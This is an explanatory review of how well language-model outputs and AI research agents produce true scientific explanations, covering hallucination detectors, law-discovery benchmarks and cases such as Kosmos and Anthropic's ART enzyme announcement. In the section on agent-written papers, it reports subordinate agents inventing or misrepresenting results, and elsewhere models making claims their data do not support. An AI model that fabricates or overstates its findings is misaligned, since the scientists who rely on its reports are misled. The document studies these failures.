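*An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* (2026) points out that methods that look for statistically surprising text can miss invalid explanations, because a model can write them with great confidence and low entropy. It seems just as possible for these methods to flag a true explanation because it is surprising. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. A detector trained on their textbooks would not have flagged that explanation,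 but might well have flagged the correct one, that a bacterium causes most ulcers.

### Signals inside the model

The finished text doesn't show the probabilities from which the program drew each token. Villani and colleagues measure the entropy of these probabilities at every token. They compare the average and highest entropy in an answer with the usual values for that model's correct answers.

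This method needs only one answer. On GPT-4o-mini, it beat semantic entropy on all eight question sets, scoring 0.62 to 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores may be slightly too high, because the study used the same 500 answers in each set for both calibration and testing. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if a model's probabilities look the same when it is wrong as when it is right, and give the example of a model trained on incorrect data.

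Other detectors read the vectors inside the model's layers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, had a model answer each of many questions ten times and marked every question as high or low in semantic entropy. They trained a simple classifier to predict the mark from the model's internal vectors during a single answer. The classifier could do this to some extent even before the model wrote its first word. This method avoids repeated sampling, which takes five to ten times as much computation as one answer, but it was somewhat less accurate. Like sampling, it would also pass a model that always gives the distance theory, because the classifier is trained to predict disagreement among answers.

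A classifier could instead learn from examples of right and wrong answers, and might then catch errors that a model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues tested one, and it performed worse when the new questions came from a different set than the training questions. A scientist working on an open problem would also have to use a classifier trained on other subjects, because nobody yet knows which explanations of the phenomenon are correct.

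Still, in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, methods that used the model's internal signals detected persistent errors better than methods that relied on uncertain wording or on disagreement between samples. Even when a wrong answer expresses no doubt, the model's internal values may differ from those behind a correct answer. That difference is evidence about the model but not about the biochemist's tube.

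### Can readers tell?

In their 2023 essay *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell doubt that experts will notice the errors that programs miss. They think small inaccuracies and oversimplifications in a confident tone are a greater danger to science than obvious inventions, and can convince experts as well as everyone else. Training removes many of the errors that are easy to check, and users who keep finding the easy facts correct may stop questioning the rest.

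As an example, in October 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to summarise the GDPR, the European data protection law. It wrote that an organisation needs explicit consent to process personal data, but consent is only one of several legal grounds. When they gave the model a list of checked facts to summarise, it got this right. Readers who know the law would probably catch the mistake, but they don't need the summary.

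The essay argues its case without an experiment, so it can't show how often experts are fooled. In Krishna and colleagues' study, judges hardly noticed when a system wrote its explanations from random documents, which fits the argument. But those judges had been asked to choose the answer they preferred, not to look for errors. A direct test would give specialists a mix of true explanations and versions with only the mechanism changed, and ask them to mark the false ones. It should include questions just outside each specialist's own work, because people are most likely to ask a model about those.

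A reader can reject an explanation if she has information that contradicts it. The biochemist can dismiss "protein came out of solution as the tube cooled" if she knows that her tube stood in a warm incubator all night, but she is relying on her knowledge of the tube rather than the explanation's wording.

### Deciding what to check first

A mediocre detector can still save a scientist a lot of work. Suppose a model has produced 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and a detector flags 65% of the false claims and 25% of the true ones. (The numbers are invented, but a miss rate of 35% is close to the average for semantic illusions.) The detector flags 130 false claims and 200 true ones. By checking only these 330 claims, about a third of the total, the scientist would find nearly two thirds of the errors.

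The other 670 claims still contain 70 false ones, or about one in ten. That may be acceptable for a first reading of the literature, but it is too many for the premises of an experiment. The remaining errors are also likely to include those the model states most consistently. If the scientist treats unflagged claims as verified, she could be worse off using the detector than being suspicious of every claim.

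Disagreement between answers can also suggest causes to test. If five answers attribute the cloudiness to protein, three to bacteria and two to salt, the biochemist has three causes to test. She can test for salt by adding water to see whether the cloudiness dissolves. Even if all ten answers had given protein as the cause, she would still have to look for bacteria.

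## What would a system need in order to produce true explanations?

A detector can show the biochemist which claims to doubt, but she still has to test her tube to learn why it turned cloudy. Most proposals for systems that could explain things include such tests. A language model generates guesses, and tests outside the model rule some of them out.

### Guess, test, revise

These systems differ in detail, but most of them go through roughly the same loop:

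1. The system states a claim specific enough to fail. "Something in the buffer changed" fits almost any result, but "the protein comes out of solution below 10 °C" doesn't. This step gets rid of explanations whose details are easy to vary.
2. It works out what rival claims predict. If cold brought the protein out of solution, warming the tube should clear it. If bacteria grew, it shouldn't. Without this step, a model can stop at the first plausible cause.
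3. It chooses a test on which the rivals disagree. Shining a light through the tube would be useless, because protein and bacteria both scatter light. This step stops a system from collecting evidence that fits every candidate equally well.
4. It runs the test through a verifier, a check independent of the model that wrote the claim, such as a proof checker, a program run or an experiment. A verifier can catch mistakes that the model would repeat however often someone asked.
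5. It revises the claim, or abstains if no candidate survives. This counters the tendency to guess and to defend an earlier mistake.

Models do fail in these ways. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 243 attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, to discover hidden physical laws by experiment. In 25.1% of the attempts, the model made claims that its own data didn't support. In 16.9% it considered too few hypotheses, and in 15.7% it kept a belief after recognising evidence against it.

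### One measurement, two laws

Suppose a system studies an unknown force between two small balls. To use invented numbers, the force is 100 units at a distance of 1 metre, and the gauge is typically off by 2 units. One candidate law is F = 100/r², an inverse-square law like Newton's, and the other is F = 100/r^1.5, where r is the distance in metres. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this change of exponent as an example of how researchers alter familiar laws to test models.

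Both candidates fit the measurement at 1 metre, so the system has to measure somewhere else.

| Distance (metres) | Force if F = 100/r² | Force if F = 100/r^1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 82.6 | 86.7 | 4.0 |
| 1.78 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 6.3 |

The difference between the two predictions is largest at 16/9 metres, or about 1.78. At 1.1 metres it is only twice the gauge's typical error, and at 4 metres it is smaller than at the peak because both forces are so weak. If the gauge's error were a fixed percentage of the reading, a longer distance would always be better, because the ratio of the two predictions is √r.

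The system measures at 1.78 metres and gets a reading of 41. The 1.5-power law's prediction is off by 1.2 units and the inverse-square law's by 9.4. If the gauge's errors follow a normal distribution, the reading is about 48,000 times as probable under the 1.5-power law. A system that started out considering the two laws equally likely should now practically discard the inverse-square law.

A reading of 20 would have favoured the inverse-square law by an even larger factor, although 20 is nearly six typical errors from that law's prediction. A system that only compares the candidates on its list would then confidently choose a false law. The system also has to check whether the best candidate fits the reading, and look for new candidates if it doesn't. One new candidate could be a force that weakens exponentially, F = 100·e^(−2(r − 1)), which would be 21 units at that distance.

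The reading of 41 distinguishes only between the two candidates. An exponential law with a different constant would also fit it, so the system would need another measurement at 4 metres to rule that law out. The exponential law predicts 3.2 units at that distance, and the 1.5-power law predicts 12.5. If the 1.5-power law passes this test, it will help explain how the balls move, but not why they attract each other.

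### When a computer can do the checking

The loop of proposing and testing works best where tests are quick, cheap and exact. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, pairs a language model with a program that scores its proposals. The model writes a short function, the scoring program runs it, and the best functions go back into the prompt for the model to improve. It doesn't matter much if most of the proposals are useless, because the scoring program discards them.

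One of FunSearch's results is easiest to understand through the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature comes in three versions, so there are 81 cards. Three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. At most 20 cards can be laid out without a set among them. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512. For any two cards, exactly one other card completes a set, so a computer can confirm the result by checking that this card is missing from the collection for each of the 130,816 pairs.

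AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies the same idea to whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a well-known method from 1969 needs 49.

For a mathematical proof, the verifier can be a program such as Lean. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Even with a formal proof, someone has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, because Lean can't.

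A checked proof can also leave a reader with no idea why the result is true. For example, one proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n goes through the six possible remainders when n is divided by 6. For 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, n³ − n equals 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120. All of these are divisible by 6, which proves the claim.

Another proof rewrites n³ − n as (n − 1)·n·(n + 1). Among three consecutive integers, one is divisible by 3 and at least one is even, so their product is divisible by 6. Lean would accept either proof, but the factorisation also explains the result. A reader who understands it can work out a new case, such as why the product of four consecutive integers is divisible by 24.

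Similarly, checking the 512 cards proves that they contain no set, but it doesn't explain why that arrangement works or show whether 513 cards are possible. FunSearch at least produces a short program that people can read, and mathematicians who studied one found symmetries that helped them get further results. A high score on practical tasks is weaker evidence than a proof, because a program that packs the test boxes efficiently might do badly with other boxes.

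### Simulated worlds with hidden laws

Researchers can test the whole loop in a simulated world whose laws they know but don't give to the model. The main difficulty is memory, since a model that produces Newton's law of gravitation from data on some orbits may only be repeating it from its training data.

*LLM-SRBench* (2025) contains 239 problems in which a model must find the formula behind a table of numbers. Of these, 111 are disguised versions of known laws. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that each law was rearranged to solve for one of its inputs. Newton's F = Gm₁m₂/r², for instance, could become r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The other 128 problems combine terms from real science with invented ones. The best score in April 2025 was 31%.

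Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) object in *NewtonBench* that a model may still recall a disguised law and rearrange it, so they changed the laws themselves. They altered exponents and other parts of 12 laws of physics to make 108 new ones, and put each into three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. The model chooses inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and a simulator returns the result. In the harder settings, the unknown law is one part of a larger system whose other equations are given to the model. An answer counts as correct if the formula has the right form, whatever its constants.

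GPT-5 found 75.9% of the laws overall, but only 40.3% of the hardest laws in the most complex systems. Measurement noise of just 0.0001 cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%. Letting models run Python code helped the weaker ones but lowered the scores of stronger ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the stronger models start fitting numbers to one formula before considering enough others.

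In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 stranger worlds and kept 11 private so that later models can't learn the answers. Some worlds contain invisible particles or extra dimensions, and in one the force periodically reverses. The model places test particles and receives slightly inaccurate records of their paths. It then submits a program that predicts new paths, along with a written explanation. Another language model grades the explanation against an expert's marking guide. To pass, the model being tested needs a prediction error below 10% and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

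Claude Opus 4.7 did best among the 11 models in the May 2026 results, passing 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions but passed only 21.7% on a single attempt and 36.4% in five. When GPT-5.5 could run more than four rounds of experiments, its predictions kept improving but its explanations didn't. The grader was another Claude model, but it rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher when both models had few rounds, so simple favouritism seems unlikely.

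Yu and colleagues provide newer scores on NewtonBench and DiscoverPhysics, but only for three lighter models. They tested these models with and without EpiCompass, a program that records each hypothesis and has the model judge which experiments support or contradict it. The best NewtonBench score was 72.1%, from Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. On DiscoverPhysics, EpiCompass cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error to a tenth of its previous level and doubled the share of worlds it passed within three attempts, to 36.4%. However, the model's explanations didn't improve overall, and their average score fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.506.

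Huang and colleagues tested more powerful models on 118 problems from current research. To measure memorization, they asked 14 models for each published formula without showing them any data. All 14 models reproduced 11 of the formulas, and no model reproduced any of another 46. In one part of the test, the models experimented on simulators that ran altered versions of the published formulas. GPT-6 scored 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, on a scale where reproducing only the published part of the formula earns 50%.

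In the other part, the models had to find formulas for real data. Between two models' formulas for the same dataset, the better-fitting one was also the more scientifically valid one only 53.6% of the time (with ties counted as half). For one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

In all these tests, the model's task is to find a law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told models only to explore a simulated room, where they could push and throw objects and build instruments. Fourteen of the 15 rooms had one altered law. A discovery counted only if the final report gave the right law and the model's own experiments supported everything in the report. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other 11 models never succeeded. GPT-6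 Astra's success rate rose to 28.6% when it had a clear task and a clue.

In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. GPT-6 Astra considered two explanations: the balls swap colours, or each ball flips to the other colour. It then made two red balls collide, which would leave both red if they swapped and turn both blue if they flipped. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping. A rule that balls flip only when their colours differ would also fit, but with two colours it makes the same predictions as swapping, and Yang and colleagues accept any mechanism that makes the same predictions.

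Claude Opus 5 also identified the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check for evidence. The check may exaggerate the contrast, because a single unsupported claim fails a report and the judge, like the winner, was an OpenAI model. Scoring the evidence separately is still useful, because a test of accuracy alone would have given full credit for a correct guess.

### Choosing experiments where the models disagree

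Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, gives the language model a smaller job. It only proposes mathematical models of a system, and conventional programs fit them, weigh them and choose the experiments. In the chemistry tests, each candidate m gets a weight proportional to

e^(−BIC/2), where BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable constants in the candidate, n is the number of measurements, and L is the probability of the data under the candidate's best-fitting version. With 25 measurements, each extra constant divides the weight by √25, or 5. To outweigh a simpler candidate, a more complicated one therefore has to make the data more than five times as probable for each constant it adds.

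The agent then looks for the experiment with the greatest expected information about which candidate is right:

χ* = argmax I(M; Y_χ | D)

In this formula, χ is a possible experiment, Y_χ is its outcome, M is the unknown correct model and D is the data so far. The exact calculation is difficult, so the agent looks for the settings at which the weighted candidates' predictions differ most. With the two force laws and the gauge described earlier, it would choose about 1.78 metres. If even the best candidate fits poorly, the agent prompts the language model for new candidates.

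One test uses 57 simulated enzyme reactions with seven adjustable settings, such as temperature and acidity. The agent starts with three measurements and chooses 22 more. In one example, it requested new candidate laws after 6 and 15 measurements, and the second request produced one that sharply reduced the error. Across the reactions, the agent predicted the results of new experiments more accurately than LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier system. It also did better than the same language model predicting directly, even when that model had the agent's data. The systems used different amounts of computing, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

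The results vary from law to law. For a reaction that depends on an inhibitor and the temperature, the agent found the right law after 15 measurements but included three unnecessary factors. LLM-AutoSciLab produced a formula that begins with 1.49 × 10⁻⁶⁹ and predicts badly. For another reaction, the agent chose the wrong law and made worse predictions than LLM-AutoSciLab.

Murphy scores predictions about new experiments and doesn't require the agent to recover the true mechanism, because different mechanisms can predict the same results. The agent also had an advantage, because its list of candidates began with nine standard mechanisms, and the test consists of nine standard mechanisms and 48 compound ones. The results therefore show that the agent can choose and combine mechanisms efficiently, which is easier than inventing a new kind of mechanism.

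### Is guessing and testing enough?

Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that people invent explanations and then look for faults in them, rather than deriving them from observations. Critics of language models who share this view conclude that a system trained on text can rearrange existing explanations but can't create new ones.

Some researchers reach a similar conclusion through different arguments. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, describe today's models as predictors rather than explainers. They think training has to organise knowledge around reusable mechanisms, because researchers can't extract mechanisms that a model never learned. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *DN-Hypo-Pipeline*, argue that a system that recombines published ideas can at best fill gaps within human knowledge.

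Lin and colleagues' solution still relies on a language model. Their program has the model describe the process behind a phenomenon, look for laws that govern the parts of that process, and derive the phenomenon from those laws, as Hempel and Oppenheim required. Human and automated judges preferred the resulting hypotheses to those from a plain prompt. This is evidence that the program produces better guesses, but judges can prefer a false hypothesis.

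The opposing position is that an unreliable source of guesses is enough if the tests are good. Popper's philosophy partly supports this position, since he thought an idea's origin has no bearing on whether it survives testing.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 guesses and one is right. A test that always passes the right guess and wrongly passes 5% of the others leaves about 51 guesses, each with only a 2% chance of being right. After three independent tests of the same quality, on average about 0.12 false guesses are left, and the chance that a remaining guess is right rises to about 89%. The model can therefore be wrong nearly all the time, as long as the right answer is among its guesses and somebody can run enough tests. Running thousands of tests is feasible in a simulator, but not when each test is a drug trial in a hospital.

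The benchmarks count against the strongest version of the critics' claim, because models have found laws that the researchers had just made up. The DiscoverPhysics worlds are the harder evidence to dismiss, because models had to explain them in words as well as find a formula. A critic could still call it rearrangement when a benchmark only changes an exponent. But even the best models consistently failed on worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles, and GPT-5.5 mostly failed because it never considered the right kind of law. The critics would expect roughly this result, although physicists have written a great deal about invisible matter and extra dimensions, so the necessary ideas were available in text. Wiemann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to too little experimentation.

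The results also show that test quality is a serious problem for the opposing position. Huang and colleagues found that weaker models came up with laws as good as the leading models' but submitted worse ones. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 26.4% to 50% over five attempts, but that would help a scientist only if she could tell which attempt had succeeded.

Having a model try to refute its own hypothesis doesn't reliably solve this. Yu and colleagues tested an agent alone, with Popper (a program that designs and runs experiments to refute the current hypothesis), and with their own EpiCompass. The table shows the percentage of laws each version found.

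| Model and test | Plain agent | With Popper | With EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, NewtonBench | 46.6 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, NewtonBench | 37.7 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, NewtonBench | 66.5 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, enzyme reactions | 64.2 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, enzyme reactions | 87.7 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, enzyme reactions | 69.1 | 67.9 | 85.2 |

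Attempts at refutation helped in three of the six cases but lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on the enzyme reactions by 17 points. Yu and colleagues don't explain that drop, but a poorly designed test might have led the model to abandon a correct law. EpiCompass did better every time, though it comes from the same researchers who ran the comparison. It reduced unsupported claims only from 25.1% to 19.8% of attempts, so keeping a careful record of the evidence doesn't guarantee that a model will interpret that evidence correctly.

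Both positions assume that someone has noticed something to explain. In one of Yang and colleagues' rooms, a red ball at rest began to move on its own. Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded the movement and continued its planned tests. GPT-6 Astra postponed its next test to find out why the ball had moved, and discovered that a hidden force was driving it north and that any push or throw switched the force off for a while.

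## How accurate are the explanations of AI systems that do research?

Most research has no verifier, such as a simulator or a proof checker, that can test a claim quickly and exactly. When a system reads papers, analyses data or proposes a laboratory experiment, people have to check the result, and they rarely have time to check all of it. In the four cases below, experts have examined at least part of the output.

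### Kosmos

The company Edison Scientific presented a system called Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad goal. For up to 12 hours, it runs many copies of two agents, which are language models that can use tools. One writes programs to analyse the data, and the other searches for papers and reads them. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. At the end, the system writes three or four reports, citing a paper or an analysis for every statement.

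Experts marked each of 102 statements from three Kosmos reports as supported or refuted. They repeated the analysis or searched the literature themselves, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had used.

| Type of statement | Accuracy | Supported statements |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

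(The study gives only the percentages. The counts are the whole numbers that fit them.)

A synthesis uses the literature to interpret the data. If the biochemist gave Kosmos a night's measurements of her tube, a data statement might be "The sample became cloudier as the temperature fell," and a literature statement might be "This protein is less soluble in the cold." The synthesis would be "The sample turned cloudy because the cold brought the protein out of solution." The first two statements could be true and the synthesis false, because bacteria growing while the tube cooled could have clouded the sample.

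Explanations of new results are mostly syntheses, so the overall figure of 79.4% overstates their accuracy. Syntheses made up less than a fifth of the statements but contained 8 of the 21 errors. If a conclusion depended on two syntheses, each with a 57.9% chance of being right, and their errors were unrelated, both would be right only about a third of the time.

With so few syntheses, their true accuracy could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. The gap between the syntheses and the other statements is probably not due to chance. But the developers chose the three reports, and another set might give different figures. The experts could also mark a statement as supported if they found support in the literature. Such support can show that a mechanism is plausible, but not that it operated in the animals or materials under study.

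One run concerned an experiment in which researchers activated nerve cells that lower body temperature in mice. The mice that cooled down had smaller brain injuries than untreated mice, but those the researchers kept warm did not. Kosmos received measurements of small molecules in the brains of 17 mice and had to find which chemical changes might explain the protection.

Kosmos found that some of the raw materials for nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, had decreased, while several finished nucleotides had increased. It concluded that the cells were recycling old material, a process called salvage. The original researchers had reached the same conclusion in work they hadn't yet published. For the 15 molecules that changed most, the two analyses agreed almost perfectly on the size of the change (an R² of 0.998). But both used the same measurements, so the agreement mainly shows that Kosmos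 did its calculations correctly.

Kosmos then tried to rule out that the cells were making more nucleotides from scratch. It found no strong correlation between the finished nucleotides and the starting materials for that process. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this can't settle the question, because the data contain the amounts of the molecules but not how fast the cells made them, and the amounts also depend on how fast the cells use them up. Researchers could find out by giving mice starting materials with labelled atoms and measuring how many of those atoms end up in nucleotides.

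Even then, they would know only that salvage increased in the cold. To learn whether salvage protects the brain, they would have to block it in cooled mice and see whether the injuries grew. The original researchers had written more cautiously that salvage "could support energy conservation".

### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, presented in February 2025, uses several language-model agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Mitchener and colleagues point out that it doesn't carry out or analyse experiments. In the best-known case, researchers had already done the experiments.

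José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting viruses. Each piece carries the instructions for a protein shell to travel in, but not for the tail that attaches the shell to a bacterium. The researchers asked the system why the same pieces turn up in many bacterial species, even though most viruses of this kind infect only a few.

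After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that the shells can attach to tails from different viruses and so reach different bacteria. Penadés's group had confirmed this in the laboratory over several years but hadn't published it, so the system couldn't have copied the result from a paper. The hypothesis is also a real explanation, because it predicts that changing the tail will change which bacteria the DNA can enter.

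However, the researchers had given the system their 2023 paper, which reported that these pieces of DNA spread by taking tails from viruses. The remaining step was to suppose that one shell could fit the tails of viruses that infect different species. Penadés has said that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system put them together.

Combining published facts can still be useful, and the researchers themselves had needed years to establish the answer. But one success doesn't show how often the system's top hypothesis is right. To measure how much the system added, someone could ask it the same question with and without the 2023 paper, then give both sets of hypotheses to specialists who didn't know the answer. Penadés could recognise the right hypothesis at once because his laboratory had already tested it.

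### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also used questions whose answers weren't yet public, but they examined everything the agents did. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field.

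The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" down into traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. The agent had to design an alarm that used something special about such a model's internal workings to warn when the model became less accurate on new data.

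People provided the questions and the equipment, fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The agents did everything else, including surveying the literature, repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1.

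The most serious fault in the second paper was its interpretation. The agent tried six internal signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original study, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

Small experiments made the problem worse. Kirgis and colleagues write that the agents dropped good hypotheses after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. If an experiment had, say, only a 30% chance of detecting a signal that works, a negative result would be weak evidence against even that one signal.

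The second paper's positive result also depended on artificial data. The agent proposed a different alarm that didn't use the model's internal workings. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

In the first paper, the agent chose the personality traits by hand, without a clear reason, and one of its measures may have been circular. David Africa, one of the original authors, thought the results came from choices made after the fact. He also complained that the heavy hedging obscured what the agent had done. An explanation can therefore fail even when its author is cautious, because qualifications don't fix a badly chosen experiment.

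The agents didn't fabricate their main results. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases where a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented something, and the agent in charge caught them all. In the second project, that agent also noticed that an apparent reversal of its finding came from a statistical error. Checking against code and data worked well here, but the agents lacked the judgement to see that accurate results didn't answer the question.

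The agents' instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and gave no option to abstain. Kalai and colleagues criticise benchmarks for creating the same incentive to answer. Kirgis and colleagues still think a human researcher would have started again much earlier, since both agents had used less than half of their budget for the model.

Two papers are too few to give a failure rate. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same faults, so the results don't depend on one model or one piece of software. The study doesn't cover the newer models that have appeared since.

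### An unusual pattern in virus DNA

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a system of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and selected 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a series of DNA repeats beside one of these genes. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes repeating units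 of about 200 DNA letters and a partner gene next to them, and names the system ART. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

People did all the laboratory work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they first re-examined data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria and found many small RNA molecules that came from the repeats. They then put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and again found small RNAs. This is good evidence that the repeats exist and that cells copy them into RNA.

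Nobody has yet explained what ART does. Perfil reports that nobody has shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs to make DNA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspects a new gene-editing mechanism. The geneticist Aaron Engelhart, who wasn't involved, replied that the results don't demonstrate gene editing or explain what is happening, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

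For now, gene editing is only a how-possibly explanation based on a resemblance to CRISPR. Researchers could begin to test it by disabling the enzyme in the virus. If the enzyme normally copies the RNAs into DNA, those copies should disappear. That result wouldn't show that the system edits genes. For that, researchers would need evidence that it changes a chosen piece of DNA.

### Who found it?

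Part of ART was already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described such an enzyme in a virus called MarsHill, along with a neighbouring region that doesn't code for a protein. Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme was known but claimed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the partner protein as parts of one system.

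Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. He says that he found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. He also says the group used the same 2022 infection data as Anthropic, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. None of this work had been published, but he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) carries a New York Times report on his account.

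Mestre told CNN that he isn't accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and couldn't prove it if he were. He thinks information about his research may have reached the model through training, but finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists contributed more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists can't see those conversations. Claude may have found the pattern independently, since different groups often reach the same result.

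The dispute over who was first doesn't make the finding less likely to be true, and it has no bearing on whether ART can edit genes. If Mestre's account is correct, a second group recognised the same system, which should slightly increase confidence in it. The increase is small where both groups relied on the same infection data, because a flaw in those data could have misled them both. The *E. coli* experiment is less exposed to that problem.

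Yoon and colleagues report that session records show Claude looking directly at the DNA and recognising the repeats. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence supports the claim that Claude noticed the pattern during the search, but it can't rule out that something in training had made this enzyme seem worth examining.

A partial test would be to ask the same model about the enzyme's neighbouring DNA without showing it the sequence, much as Huang and colleagues asked models for published formulas without giving them any data. If the model described the repeats, it had probably learned about them beforehand. If it couldn't, training could still have influenced the search in a less obvious way. To judge how much the scientists contributed, outsiders would need the full instructions and a record of any earlier searches that found nothing.

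### Which claims failed, and what checking costs

The cases are too different to combine into one error rate, and only the Kosmos study graded enough statements to compare types of claim. The developers also chose which discoveries to publicise from Kosmos and the enzyme search, so failures may be missing.

| Case | Held up | Failed or remains open | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Most data analyses and statements about the literature | 8 of 19 syntheses | Experts, for statements from three reports |
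| AI co-scientist | The explanation of how the DNA spreads | How much the system added to its sources | A laboratory that already had the answer |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The engineering and some minor findings | The main conclusions of both papers | Authors of the original studies |
| ART | The repeats and the small RNAs | The system's function and who found it first | Anthropic's scientists, before peer review |

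Interpretation was the weakest part in the Kosmos and Kirgis cases, and in the ART case nobody yet knows whether the proposed function is right. The AI co-scientist's hypothesis is the exception, but the system had the advantage of a precise question from experts and a paper that contained much of the answer.

None of the studies reports how many hours experts spent checking, a figure that would help a laboratory decide whether such a system saves time. Kirgis and colleagues say only that a thorough review takes days and requires experts on the exact question, so they studied just two papers. Their graders had already spent months on the same problems.

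Mitchener and colleagues estimate how much human work Kosmos replaces. Seven research groups thought the findings from a full run would have taken them about six months. A separate estimate, which assumes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for an analysis, is 4.1 months. Neither estimate subtracts the time needed to find the false statements.

Their assumptions allow a rough estimate of the checking time. Repeating 55 analyses at two hours each takes 110 hours, and reading one paper for each of the 28 literature statements takes another 7. The total is 117 hours for three reports, or about 39 hours per report. A run with three or four reports would therefore need three to four working weeks of checking. This is still much less than four months, and the estimate could be too high if several statements share an analysis.

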